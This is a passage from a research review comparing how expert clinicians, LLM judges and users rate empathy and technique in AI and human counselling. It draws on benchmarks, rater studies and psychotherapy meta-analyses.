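*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used answers that differed much more. It collected four answers to each of 100 questions from a public counselling forum, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. A hundred mental health professionals scored the answers without knowing who had written them, with five scoring each answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for empathy and 0.82 for both overall quality and specificity (how well an answer is tailored to the person). Clinicians can evidently agree about empathy as well as they agree about other aspects of an answer, at least when the answers are short, written and very uneven in quality.

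Nine LLM judges scored the same answers. The table gives their average marks for empathy out of 5. The last two columns give the gap between the highest and lowest of the four averages, first for empathy and then for specificity.

| Rater | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human therapists | Empathy gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.76 | 2.72 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
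| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 4.88 | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.15 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.99 | 4.82 | 4.80 | 4.44 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 4.96 | 4.88 | 4.63 | 4.55 | 0.41 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 (2024) | 4.95 | 4.89 | 4.57 | 4.60 | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 4.69 | 4.01 | 3.60 | 3.73 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 4.32 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 4.57 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 3.50 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
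| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 4.80 | 4.14 | 4.04 | 3.91 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.96 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Six of the nine judges ranked the four sources in the same order as the experts. Two others swapped only the bottom two, which the experts had scored almost equally. These judges can tell which source writes more empathic answers.

Every judge scored the differences as smaller than the experts did, and most shrank the gap in empathy more than the gap in specificity. The experts found a bigger gap in empathy, while eight of the nine judges scored a bigger gap in specificity. The median judge's gap was about half the experts' for empathy and about four fifths of theirs for specificity. If a developer added up a judge's marks, an unusually empathic counsellor would lose part of the advantage that experts would have given her. Specificity isn't technique in the sense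 of setting an agenda or homework, but the bias is in the direction critics suspect.

Leniency and compression are separate faults. GPT-5 was barely lenient, with an average empathy mark of 3.4 against the experts' 3.3, yet its gap was still only 0.85. Badawi and colleagues suggest correcting systematic bias by calibration, which in their example means subtracting a constant from a judge's marks. That would correct leniency but not compression, which requires spreading the marks further apart.

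The experts gave GPT-4's and Gemini's answers almost the same overall mark (3.28 and 3.26) but found GPT-4's clearly more empathic. All nine judges gave Gemini the higher overall mark, by between 0.08 and 0.61. Li and colleagues present this as a failure to reproduce the experts' ranking, but a difference of 0.02 is too small to treat as a ranking. Eight of the nine judges had also scored GPT-4's answers as more empathic, so they recognised the empathy but gave it little weight in their overall marks. The judges may also have marked GPT-4 down more than the experts did for declining to answer about a third of the questions and recommending a professional.

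The judges were much worse at noticing language that could hurt. At least two experts had marked each of 82 sentences in the human therapists' answers as toxic, a label that covered harmful, dismissive and stigmatising remarks. No judge found more than two of these sentences, so a counsellor who was occasionally dismissive would lose almost no marks.

### Credit for stock phrases

A Japanese study comes closest to testing whether judges favour mechanical counsellors, because two of its counsellors followed a rigid routine. In *Evaluating AI Counseling in Japanese* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3 Opus played clients with problems at work. One counsellor was GPT-4 Turbo, instructed only to be supportive and encouraging. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both with a structured prompt. They had to paraphrase what the client said, wait for an answer, paraphrase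 that too, and only then ask the next question from a fixed list of seven. They had to ask every question, even if the answer already seemed clear.

Fifteen experts and three AI judges from 2025 (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored the dialogues on the four overall marks of the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code and on a general rating that the researchers added. The judges were most generous on the general rating, where they gave 1.5 to 2.0 points more than the experts on a five-point scale. Of the code's two technical marks, the judges came closest to the experts on encouraging change talk, with a difference of 0.1 to 0.75 points. On the other, not dwelling on reasons against change, they gave 1.1 to 1.8 points more than the experts, one of the largest gaps.

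Kiuchi and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the judges' and the experts' marks for empathy. The judges' marks were still about 0.8 to 1.1 points higher, but a gap of that size can fail to reach significance with only fifteen experts whose marks varied a good deal. The comparison between counsellors is more informative. The table gives the empathy marks that the researchers' statistical model implies for a female client in her twenties.

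| Rater | Claude 3 Opus, structured | GPT-4 Turbo, structured | GPT-4 Turbo, encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.30 | 3.20 | 2.26 |
| o3 | 3.93 | 3.79 | 3.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 3.65 | 3.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.15 | 3.98 | 3.93 |

The experts rated the structured GPT-4 Turbo counsellor almost a full point higher than the encouraging one. Gemini scored the two almost equally, and Claude scored the encouraging version higher. All three judges erred in the same direction, so their error looks like bias rather than noise. Kiuchi and colleagues think the judges rewarded politeness and positive language and gave credit whenever the counsellor did nothing obviously wrong. The experts complained that the encouraging counsellor relied on generic encouragement and hurried to finish without exploring the problem.

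This supports only half of the premise, because the undeserved credit for warm stock phrases went to the counsellor with the least technique. The experts called the structured GPT-4 Turbo monotonous and mechanical, yet they gave it higher marks for empathy, relative to its rival, than the judges' preferences would suggest. A mechanical counsellor could gain from the same bias by adding warm phrases, as many chatbots do. The study had only eighteen combinations of client and counsellor, so its results may not hold for other conversations.

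When Claude scored the same dialogues repeatedly, the intraclass correlation for a single empathy mark was 0.31, compared with 0.85 for o3. Averaging Claude's repeated marks raised the correlation to 0.73 by reducing noise, but it would not remove Claude's bias towards the encouraging counsellor.

Experts may also mistake technique for empathy. In Meng and colleagues' study, the two counsellor models that experts rated highest for empathy were also the two that asked mostly open questions. This is a correlation across only six models, and open questions can show real interest. But if the experts do have this bias, a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would have it too.

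### Length and a judge's own style

LLM judges in many fields tend to prefer longer answers. In counselling, a longer reply can cover more of a rubric. Under one of Kumar and colleagues' frameworks, judges assess how much effort the responder put into writing, which is hard to judge except by length and detail. But the evidence that length distorts counselling scores is weak. Li and colleagues limited every answer to 250 words, so length can explain little of their results, and padding the counsellor's replies did not raise scores in *TherapyGym*.

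There are stronger signs that judges favour their own family of models. Of the nine judges in *CounselBench*, only Gemini 1.5 Pro rated its own answers as more empathic than GPT-4's, and it also preferred them overall by the widest margin. In the Japanese study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored Claude 3 Opus 0.74 points above GPT-4 Turbo for empathy when both followed the same routine, whereas the experts scored it only 0.10 points above.

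Meng and colleagues tested whether GPT-5-Nano inflated its own marks and concluded that it did not, because it gave its own dialogues 4.45 on average and GLM-5 gave them 4.69. This difference mostly shows that GPT-5-Nano marked good dialogues more strictly. It was stricter still with its closest rivals, marking Phi-4 0.47 points and Llama 3.1 0.57 points lower than GLM-5 did, and it ranked itself first, while GLM-5 ranked Phi-4 first. But it marked the two weakest models higher than GLM-5 did, so using a narrower range of scores could have produced the same pattern.

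A judge that gives higher scores to models from its own family is a serious problem for anyone comparing models from different companies. This bias favours mechanical counsellors only if models in that family tend to counsel mechanically.

### Whether clearer anchors help

Kumar and colleagues argue that clear definitions make raters more reliable. Experts' agreement averaged 0.41 and 0.46 on the two frameworks whose definitions the researchers criticise as unclear, and 0.55 on the researchers' own framework, whose questions are about particular behaviours. But agreement was highest, at 0.60, on the framework whose questions are mostly about how a reply would make someone feel. Each framework also had its own set of conversations, so the wording may not explain the differences.

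Other results are just as hard to fit to a simple rule. Aquilina and colleagues took their questions from the framework about particular behaviours, trained their annotators and checked their understanding, yet agreement on empathy stayed below 0.5. The professionals in Li and colleagues' study reached an agreement of 0.83 with a one-sentence definition, although the researchers had refined the questionnaire through three rounds of pilot studies.

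Strict anchors may at least make judges less lenient. In the Japanese study, a counsellor could get full marks for empathy only by understanding what the client meant but had not yet said. The judges were less generous on empathy than on the general rating, and Kiuchi and colleagues suggest this was because the judges recognised that politeness alone couldn't meet the standard. They still favoured the encouraging counsellor. The researchers propose telling judges exactly which behaviours should gain or lose marks, but they haven't tested this.

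Making an anchor easier to apply can also change what it rewards. To rate understanding, Kumar and colleagues ask how far the supporter demonstrated it by paraphrasing. This gives raters something definite to look for, but it favours parroting a client's words over asking a perceptive question. A better anchor would refer to the client's side of the conversation, for example by requiring the judge to name something the client implied and show where the counsellor responded to it.

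## Studies comparing technique scores with felt support

The third premise of the objection is that rubric scores don't match what clients feel. A direct test would have real people talk to several AI counsellors and say how well each one understood them, while observers scored the same conversations with a rubric. The premise would hold if people felt no better understood by the highest-scoring counsellors than by the others. The closest studies are incomplete tests because some apply a rubric to whole sessions without asking the clients, and others ask the clients but use a different kind of score.

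### The same clients, counselled twice

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) compared sessions held by people with sessions held by a language model. The people were volunteers with 25 to 40 hours of CBT training who counsel strangers by text on an online platform. Seven of them spent over a year writing instructions to make OpenAI's models counsel in the same way. They tested successive versions in 109 sessions about their own problems, discussed the results weekly, and ended up using GPT-4 (2023).

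The researchers then recreated 27 of the platform's published sessions with GPT-4 as the counsellor, using messages the original client had written. Three licensed clinical psychologists scored all 54 sessions on the CTRS. They weren't told which counsellors were human, but the volunteers' small talk and GPT-4's long explanations may have revealed it. The paper reports average scores for both kinds of counsellor on seven items.

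| Item | Volunteers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| Understanding | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| Collaboration | 4.12 | 2.90 |
| Pacing | 3.65 | 3.40 |
| Guided discovery | 3.90 | 2.50 |
| Focus on key thoughts | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| CBT techniques | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Iftikhar and colleagues see a trade-off: people were better at the relationship, while GPT-4 followed CBT procedures more closely. Among these marks, only the one for agenda fits this picture of GPT-4, which resembles the mechanical counsellor in the objection. GPT-4 scored a full point lower than the volunteers on CBT techniques. The evidence that it followed the procedures more closely comes mainly from comments by the psychologists, who praised its sessions as organised and focused on CBT.

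The psychologists also gave the volunteers higher CTRS marks than GPT-4 overall. On these seven items, the volunteers' averages add up to 26.5 out of 42 and GPT-4's to 22.1. This matches the psychologists' view that the volunteers had the better relationship with clients.

This happened because CTRS scores depend partly on skill. For example, the automatic judge in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) must give 0 to a counsellor who relies on "debate, lecture, or cross-examination". The psychologists complained of this in GPT-4, which scored lowest on guided discovery. One wrote that its long explanations made a session seem "more of a lecture than a therapy session". Another recalled a supervisor who told trainees to "paint by numbers" at first and become more flexible later, and said GPT-4 seemed to be at the first stage.

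The volunteer asked one client whether his panic attacks were new, and eventually worked out that he had recently become a father and felt pressure from his culture's expectations of fathers. GPT-4's input also mentioned the panic attacks and a child, but its response didn't include a question about whether the child was a recent arrival.

#### What the recorded lines could not show

The clients had written their messages to the volunteers, so they could not react to GPT-4. Two of the researchers picked out the messages in which a client described an event, thought, feeling or behaviour, and pasted in the matching message when GPT-4 asked about one of these. Clients couldn't object if GPT-4 lectured them, and the researchers had no answer to paste in if it asked a good question that the volunteer hadn't thought of. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations would probably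 have gone differently. They chose this design to avoid exposing distressed people to an untested chatbot.

The problem is worst for collaboration and guided discovery, since a counsellor can't do either without a client who responds. Those two items account for 2.6 points of the volunteers' 4.4-point lead. Without them, the volunteers are still ahead by 1.75 points, mostly because of their scores for understanding and CBT techniques.

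The choice of sessions probably favoured the volunteers too. The platform asked clients for permission to publish only after a session had ended, and people who disliked their session were presumably less likely to agree. GPT-4's coldness was also partly deliberate. Its instructors considered giving it a persona but decided against it because they thought some of what people contribute to a session would be unethical to automate. A chatbot that refers to its own experience is inventing it, and the paper lists this among the risks of "deceptive empathy".

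The psychologists disagreed about warmth. Their agreement on the volunteers' interpersonal effectiveness was only 0.26, compared with more than 0.60 for most items, because small talk and personal stories sometimes built trust and sometimes wasted the session. Because nobody asked the clients which effect these had, the study is good evidence of how experts apply the CTRS but only indirect evidence of what clients feel.

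### A chatbot with clients who could answer back

Arthur Herbener and colleagues let people talk directly to a chatbot in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate problems, such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations, each had one half-hour session of CBT. A second language model tracked the conversation and the time, and guided the chatbot through getting acquainted, working out the problem, trying an intervention and finishing politely. Students and chatbot exchanged 49 messages on average, about five times as many as in a *TherapyGym* conversation.

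Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts out of 66 on the same CBT scale. The chatbot reached the usual pass mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions, and its adjusted average was 38.1. Human therapists averaged 40.3 on the scale across 18 studies that Herbener and colleagues pooled for comparison.

The therapists' small overall lead of 0.30 standard deviations depends on which studies of therapists one trusts. The chatbot was 0.08 standard deviations behind the therapists in the six studies of high methodological quality, a difference that could easily be chance, and 0.52 ahead of those in the five studies of medium quality. The therapists' overall lead must therefore come mostly from the weakest studies.

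The pattern across items was nearly the reverse of the one in Iftikhar and colleagues' study. The chatbot beat human therapists on general skills, which include communicating empathy, validating feelings and working together. It did worse on CBT-specific skills, such as identifying key beliefs, guiding the student to new insights and fitting the intervention to the person, and this lowered its total score. On this rubric, the chatbot therefore got more credit for apparent warmth than for knowledge.

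Several things could explain the difference. The students could reply to the chatbot, which had instructions to spend time establishing a connection. The raters also knew that they were scoring a machine, while Iftikhar and colleagues' psychologists didn't. The comparison with therapists is indirect, because the pooled studies involved different clients and different raters, who could usually hear or see the session. Dolan quotes Herbener's warning that equal scores would not mean the chatbot and the therapists were equally effective.

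Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports that, in a side-by-side comparison, a psychiatrist experienced in CBT consistently scored better than ChatGPT at delivering the therapy by text. The comparison included only one human therapist, so the result may reflect that psychiatrist's particular ability.

Although their studies differed, Iftikhar and colleagues and Herbener and colleagues both found that chatbots had trouble helping clients reach their own conclusions and adapting the method to the person. Critics of mechanical counselling would expect this weakness, but the chatbots received low marks for it on the rubrics in both studies.

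### Single replies that readers prefer

AI usually does much better when people rate one reply at a time. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists answer. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, in versions available by November 2024. The raters, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, were not told that some answers came from AI.

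The public rated the AI answers higher on all five questions, including whether an answer was "encouraging and supportive" and whether it was respectful, accepting and non-judgemental. The therapists also tended to rate the AI answers higher, although many of those differences would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI counselling reads as cold. Being able to tell the AI and human answers apart made no significant difference to the public's ratings, so readers were not simply favouring whichever answer they took to be human.

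Even so, about three quarters of the public said they would rather go to a human therapist, and 70 per cent of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice people get in therapy. People can think an answer is good and still want someone to be accountable for it. The therapists whose answers did worse were also writing on a message board, and Wang, Keedy and colleagues point out that answers there vary in depth and may fall short of professional standards.

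#### Knowledge and empathy together

*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (2025) offers a small test of whether models that know more about a therapy write less empathic replies. Behavioural activation is a form of CBT that helps depressed people return to activities they find rewarding. Eight trainee psychotherapists in Hannover and six language models answered twenty multiple-choice questions and responded to ten scenarios, such as a patient crying because a task had been too difficult. The models, all from spring 2024 or earlier, were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5, Claude Opus, Llama 3 70B and Command R+.

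Both groups then took the test again. The trainees had attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks to study the materials, while the models received the same materials in their prompts (shortened for Llama 3). Two licensed psychotherapists scored the written responses from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

| Quality | Trainees before | Trainees after | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
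| Adherence | 2.79 | 3.54 | 3.31 | 3.96 |
| Empathy | 3.14 | 3.64 | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Quality of validation | 2.78 | 3.43 | 3.78 | 4.08 |

The models scored higher than the trainees on every measure in both rounds. Their lead in factual knowledge is much less certain. They averaged 61 out of 100 on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 52 for the trainees, but with so few participants that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The difference in empathy met the study's strict standard for significance only in the second round.

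The change between rounds is more relevant to the objection. When the models received the training materials, their adherence scores rose by 0.65 points and their empathy scores stayed the same. Both scores rose among the trainees. None of these changes was significant after correction, but there is no sign that following the therapy more closely reduced empathy in either group. Contrary to what critics would expect, the two psychotherapists also agreed more closely on empathy (an intraclass correlation of 0.78) than on adherence (0.55).

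The trainees had ninety minutes to answer twenty multiple-choice and thirty open questions on paper, or less than two minutes for each. This put them at a disadvantage unrelated to therapy, because a hurried note can easily look less empathic than a fluent paragraph. As in Wang, Keedy and colleagues' study, the patients were fictional, so readers judged the empathy.

#### More reassurance, more advice and fewer questions

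*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), by Till Scholich and colleagues, examines what counsellors do rather than how much readers like it. Seventeen therapists and several chatbots answered the same scripted messages from two fictional clients. One client was caught between his girlfriend and his family, and the other described depression and social anxiety and later became suicidal. The chatbots included ChatGPT (running GPT-4), Pi and Replika, as they stood on 1 May 2024. Two raters counted how often each therapist and chatbot showed various behaviours.

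| What the responder did | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client said or did | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Named a feeling | 1.4 | 1.4 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, except in naming feelings, where there was no difference. The chatbots taught and advised more than the therapists, but they also affirmed and reassured more, so "knowledge over warmth" is a poor description of what was wrong with them. The problem was that they did less to find out about the client.

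The therapists said much the same when they read the chatbots' replies. They thought the chatbots validated and reflected feelings well, but noticed that the chatbots gave advice without asking how long the couple had been together or what the family's culture was like. One therapist objected that a tip about relaxing activities was so generic that it felt dismissive. A rubric that rewarded validation and technique could rank these chatbots above the therapists, but they would get less credit on an item for guided discovery or for asking how the client has taken something.

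These counts also help address the main doubt about Iftikhar and colleagues' design, which is that a fixed script may make a counsellor look less collaborative. Scholich and colleagues also used a fixed script, so no question got a real answer, but the therapists still asked for detail almost twice as often as the chatbots. The script therefore doesn't explain why the chatbots asked so little.

### Why a good reply can make a poor session

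A forum answer has to be complete, because the writer may not get another chance. One of the five questions used by Wang, Keedy and colleagues was whether the response answered the question. A counsellor who wrote back "What happened the last time you tried to talk to him?" would do badly on this measure, although that reply could be the best thing to say at the start of a session.

Suppose a woman writes, "I had another row with my sister. I don't see the point of going home for Christmas." One counsellor sends 150 words that acknowledge how painful family conflict is, explain all-or-nothing thinking and suggest four ways to prepare for the visit. Another asks, "What was it about this time?" Ten minutes later, the second counsellor may know that the row was about who would look after their mother, while the first is still giving advice about Christmas. Yet most readers comparing the two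 replies would call the long one more supportive and more expert.

Length is a large part of this. In Scholich and colleagues' study, the chatbots wrote an average of 1,415 words across the two scenarios and the therapists wrote 393. Iftikhar and colleagues note that earlier studies of isolated replies attributed AI's success partly to its longer and more positive messages. Their psychologists and volunteers saw the length as a weakness, because a counsellor who does most of the talking leaves the client little to do. Iftikhar and colleagues argue that a human counsellor's empathy is spread across a session, through questions, brief remarks such as "Oh wow", and a growing sense of working together. Any one of those messages would score poorly if rated alone.

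This explains why a chatbot can rate higher in a comparison of replies but lower in a comparison of sessions. Chatbots don't always seem cold over a whole session, though. Herbener and colleagues' raters read entire sessions and still gave the chatbot higher marks for general skills than therapists usually get. Length matters less if the chatbot keeps its messages short and the client can interrupt.

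### Observers and the people who came for help

All the ratings discussed so far come from people reading somebody else's conversation. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) also asked the users. They built Carebot, a chatbot for young people who look after a relative or friend, by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 27B (2025) on 9,500 synthetic conversations. Another model, GLM 5.2 (2026), wrote these conversations, using transcripts of real carers as examples.

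To test Carebot, the researchers collected 54 passages from interviews with carers and had both Carebot and the original Gemma reply to each. GLM 5.2 judged each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same reply both times. It preferred Carebot in 39 of the 46 pairs that counted (85 per cent). Human reviewers who didn't know which model had written each reply also clearly preferred Carebot. They described its replies as warmer and less templated, and the original model's replies as good but generic.

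Ninety people aged 17 to 24 from across India, most of them students, then chatted with one of the two models about subjects they chose themselves, 45 with each. Their overall ratings were almost identical, at 7.38 out of 10 for Carebot and 7.44 for the original model. But 49 per cent of Carebot's users thought its replies were too practical, compared with 13 per cent of the original model's users, a difference that remained significant after correction for nine comparisons. Carebot's users also rated its tone lower on average, at 3.73 out of 5 against 4.09, although this difference could be due to chance.

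The reviewers found Carebot warmer than the original model, but many of Carebot's users wanted more emotional support from it. This is some of the clearest evidence that observers and recipients can disagree. It doesn't show that the original model got the balance right, because 47 per cent of that model's users found it too emotional. Forty per cent of the original model's users and 29 per cent of Carebot's thought the balance was about right, which is not a reliable difference.

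#### How much Carebot shows about rubrics

The study's judge chose the better reply, and the other automatic scores measured how closely replies resembled reference answers written by GLM 5.2. None of these methods used a rubric from psychological theory or measured whether the user wanted advice or a listener. A judge scoring guided discovery or collaboration might have detected that Carebot gave advice too soon, or might have missed it too.

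The result also depended on the judge. GLM 5.2 had written Carebot's training conversations, so it may have been recognising its own style. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), preferred each model in 14 pairs. This split is weak evidence either way, because the judge chose whichever reply came first 70 per cent of the time and gave contradictory verdicts on the other 26 pairs.

The contrast between 85 per cent and equal ratings may also mean less than it seems to, because a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred replies are. If Carebot's replies were very slightly better every time, a careful judge could choose them in every pair, while users who saw only one model would hardly notice. The complaint about practical replies is more informative, because users noticed something the tests had not detected.

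Garg and colleagues assigned people to the two models by time slot instead of at random. About seven in ten of the original model's users had caring duties, compared with about half of Carebot's. The difference in balance remained large after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, but this can't rule out other differences between the groups. Both models also had instructions to be practical and concise. Carebot may have followed them more closely, but the researchers kept no conversations that could show whether it did.

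Garg and colleagues suggest that the test results differed from users' judgments partly because the tests used isolated messages, and partly because observers judge empathy differently from recipients. They cite a study in which clinicians reading answers to patients' questions rated a chatbot's answers as more empathic than physicians' answers, and another in which people who had taken part in conversations rated chatbots as less empathic than human partners. This might be because the person asking for help knows what she left out of her message and whether the reply addressed it. An outside reader sees only the message, so a reply that responds well to its words can seem perceptive.

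#### When users and an algorithm agree

Observers and recipients sometimes agree. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025), 28 people and an algorithm rated the empathy of four versions of a chatbot. The same version had the highest average in both sets of ratings for expressing warmth and care. Neither set differed significantly between versions in interpretation, which is how well a chatbot conveys its understanding of what someone is going through.

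With only four versions to compare, the agreement on the warmest could be luck. But the study comes closer than most to the direct test, and it doesn't support the third premise. In written comments, some users called one generally well-liked version "scripted" and said it lacked "genuine curiosity", which is close to the critics' complaint. Yet users' total empathy ratings for the four versions did not differ significantly, so asking clients for numerical ratings may not be enough to detect mechanical counselling either.

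### What the authors of these tests concede

Some researchers who build or use theory-based measures have pointed out their limits. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022), Sharma, Lin and colleagues tested a system that advises volunteers on a support platform how to make their replies more empathic. Members of the platform compared replies written with and without this advice, and a model based on psychological theory scored each reply from 0 to 6. The researchers write that the model measures the empathy expressed in a reply, not the empathy perceived by the person who asked for support. They used both measures because they also doubted that untrained members could judge empathy as psychologists define it. Neither measure included ratings from the people who had written the original posts.

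*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of automatic judges for simulated counselling in Japanese, gives the warning closest to the critics' own. It cautions that a dialogue can "appear empathic and orderly" while the counsellor overlooks the client's mixed feelings or moves to advice too early. It adds that a model may reproduce the form of empathic talk without responding to what the client means, and that a judge's consistent scores don't make an evaluation valid. The paper presents these as reasons to check automatic judges against experts, not as a finding that mechanical counsellors have outscored better ones.

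*PsychePass* (2026) ranks counsellor models through tournaments, running 4,400 turns with simulated clients for each model. The paper acknowledges that these clients lack the unpredictability and emotional depth of real ones, and that text can't show the non-verbal behaviour on which a working alliance partly depends. These gaps could hide a counsellor's failure to make clients feel understood, but they affect any score taken from a simulated text conversation, whether for technique or warmth.

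Builders can also write a standard for technique that penalises mechanical use. *EFT-CoT* (2026), which is based on emotion-focused therapy, scores professional structure separately from empathic depth. It defines a well-structured reply as one that explores the problem gradually and avoids "premature advice-giving". If the judge notices that a counsellor has rushed a grieving client into an exercise, the counsellor should therefore lose marks for structure as well as empathy.

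Two groups of builders worry more about the opposite error. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) argues that existing tests use simulated clients who cooperate too readily, so counsellors earn inflated scores through "superficial empathy". The paper introduces simulated clients who resist, and a measure that gives more weight to how the counsellor handles less predictable moments. It acknowledges that another of its measures, which counts the specific things a counsellor mentions, can't tell clinically important details from trivial ones. A counsellor could raise that score by repeating names and places from the client's story.

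Wang and colleagues, who built CARE-Bench, found that most models scored poorly on confrontation, the technique of helping clients notice and examine their own inconsistencies. When a client said something contradictory or irrational, the models tended to preserve "surface-level harmony". The same models would have scored higher on a test that dropped confrontation to give more weight to warmth.

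## Whether technique or the relationship predicts clients' improvement

The objection's fourth premise is that what clients feel matters to whether they improve. Researchers can't test this with simulated clients, who have no illness to recover from, but they have studied it for decades with human therapists. They measure some quality of the therapy, such as the therapist's empathy, and check whether clients who got more of it improved more. The most useful summaries are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies.

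### What the pooled studies found

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients. The working alliance correlated with outcome at 0.28, and only 2 per cent of the studies found a negative correlation. The correlation was about the same whoever rated the alliance, and in 23 studies of therapy over the internet. Earlier meta-analyses, going back to 1991, found correlations between 0.21 and 0.29.

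Empathy predicts improvement equally well. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) also found a correlation of 0.28, across 82 groups with 6,138 clients. In Elliott and colleagues' 2011 analysis, clients' ratings of empathy correlated with outcome at 0.32, observers' at 0.25 and therapists' own at 0.20. The difference between clients and observers could be due to chance. This is encouraging for people who build rubrics, because it suggests that a trained observer's impression of empathy predicts recovery nearly as well as the client's own. Therapists' accuracy in guessing how clients would describe themselves had no reliable relation to outcome (0.08).

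Technique predicts improvement less well than the relationship does. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, found correlations with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither statistically significant. They thought that the two might matter little for symptoms, but warned that the studies differed too much for the averages to be reliable. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, repeated the analysis with 62 studies and found that competence was significantly related to outcome but adherence still was not.

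| Quality of the therapy | Correlation with outcome | 95 per cent interval | Groups of clients | Variation in outcome explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.30 | 295 | 8% |
| Empathy | 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 82 | 8% |
| Competence | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.26 | 32 | 3% |
| Adherence | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.16 | 37 | Under 1% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. To see what a correlation means for clients, we can split them into the half with the better alliance and the half with the worse. If alliance and outcome both follow a bell curve, the share of the first half who also end up among the better half of outcomes is:

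½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With a correlation of 0.28, 59 per cent of clients with better alliances improve more than the typical client, compared with 41 per cent of those with worse alliances. The figures are 55 and 45 per cent for competence, and 52 and 48 per cent for adherence. So plenty of people recover despite a poor alliance, and nobody could use these numbers to predict one client's result. But a chatbot can have many thousands of users, so a difference of this size affects a lot of people.

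Alliance and empathy overlap, so the shares they explain can't be added together to make 16 per cent. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a review of 53 studies, found that the alliance tends to be better when the therapist seems more empathic.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The figures for the relationship may be too high, because the same client often rates both the alliance and her own symptoms. If she feels hopeful that day, both ratings may improve. Trained raters scored the sessions in the studies of competence, so it is fairer to compare the 0.17 from those studies with the 0.25 for observers' ratings of empathy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

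Competence also includes more than technique. On the CTRS, for example, a therapist can score highly partly by being good with people. Webb and colleagues found that competence predicted outcome less well in studies that controlled for the alliance, but only 11 of the 91 results in Power and colleagues' review came from such studies. Adherence, a purer measure of technique, hardly predicts outcome at all. On average, then, critics are right that doing what the theory prescribes is a poor guide to whether clients get better.

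Another difficulty is that each therapist treats many clients. If a therapist is both skilled at CBT and easy to talk to, and her clients do well, an analysis that ignores who treated whom may attribute their improvement to her CBT. In seven studies that took account of this, competence correlated with outcome at 0.03. But these studies had only 517 clients in total, and the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the true figure could still be 0.17. In three other studies that also allowed for differences between therapists, the correlation with outcome was 0.23 for "integrity", which is roughly the same as fidelity. However, researchers define integrity so inconsistently that it is hard to know what predicted the improvement.

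The link between competence and outcome also varies widely between therapies, which the averages don't show. Power and colleagues found the strongest link in cognitive therapy and a negative one in emotion-focused therapy. They suggest that CBT therapists have more to get right, since they must use complicated techniques while staying collaborative and empathic. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a meta-analysis of CBT alone, in which competence correlated with outcome at 0.24 for mixed disorders and 0.38 for depression. That analysis covered only seven studies, but 0.38 is higher than the alliance's average correlation with outcome.

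*Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar result for social anxiety. Five trained raters scored therapists' competence from two videotaped sessions per client, and other assessors judged how much the client had improved. Clients of more competent therapists did better on both the general rating of improvement and a scale of social anxiety. These results are more relevant to a test based on the CTRS, such as *TherapyGym*, than averages across every kind of therapy are.

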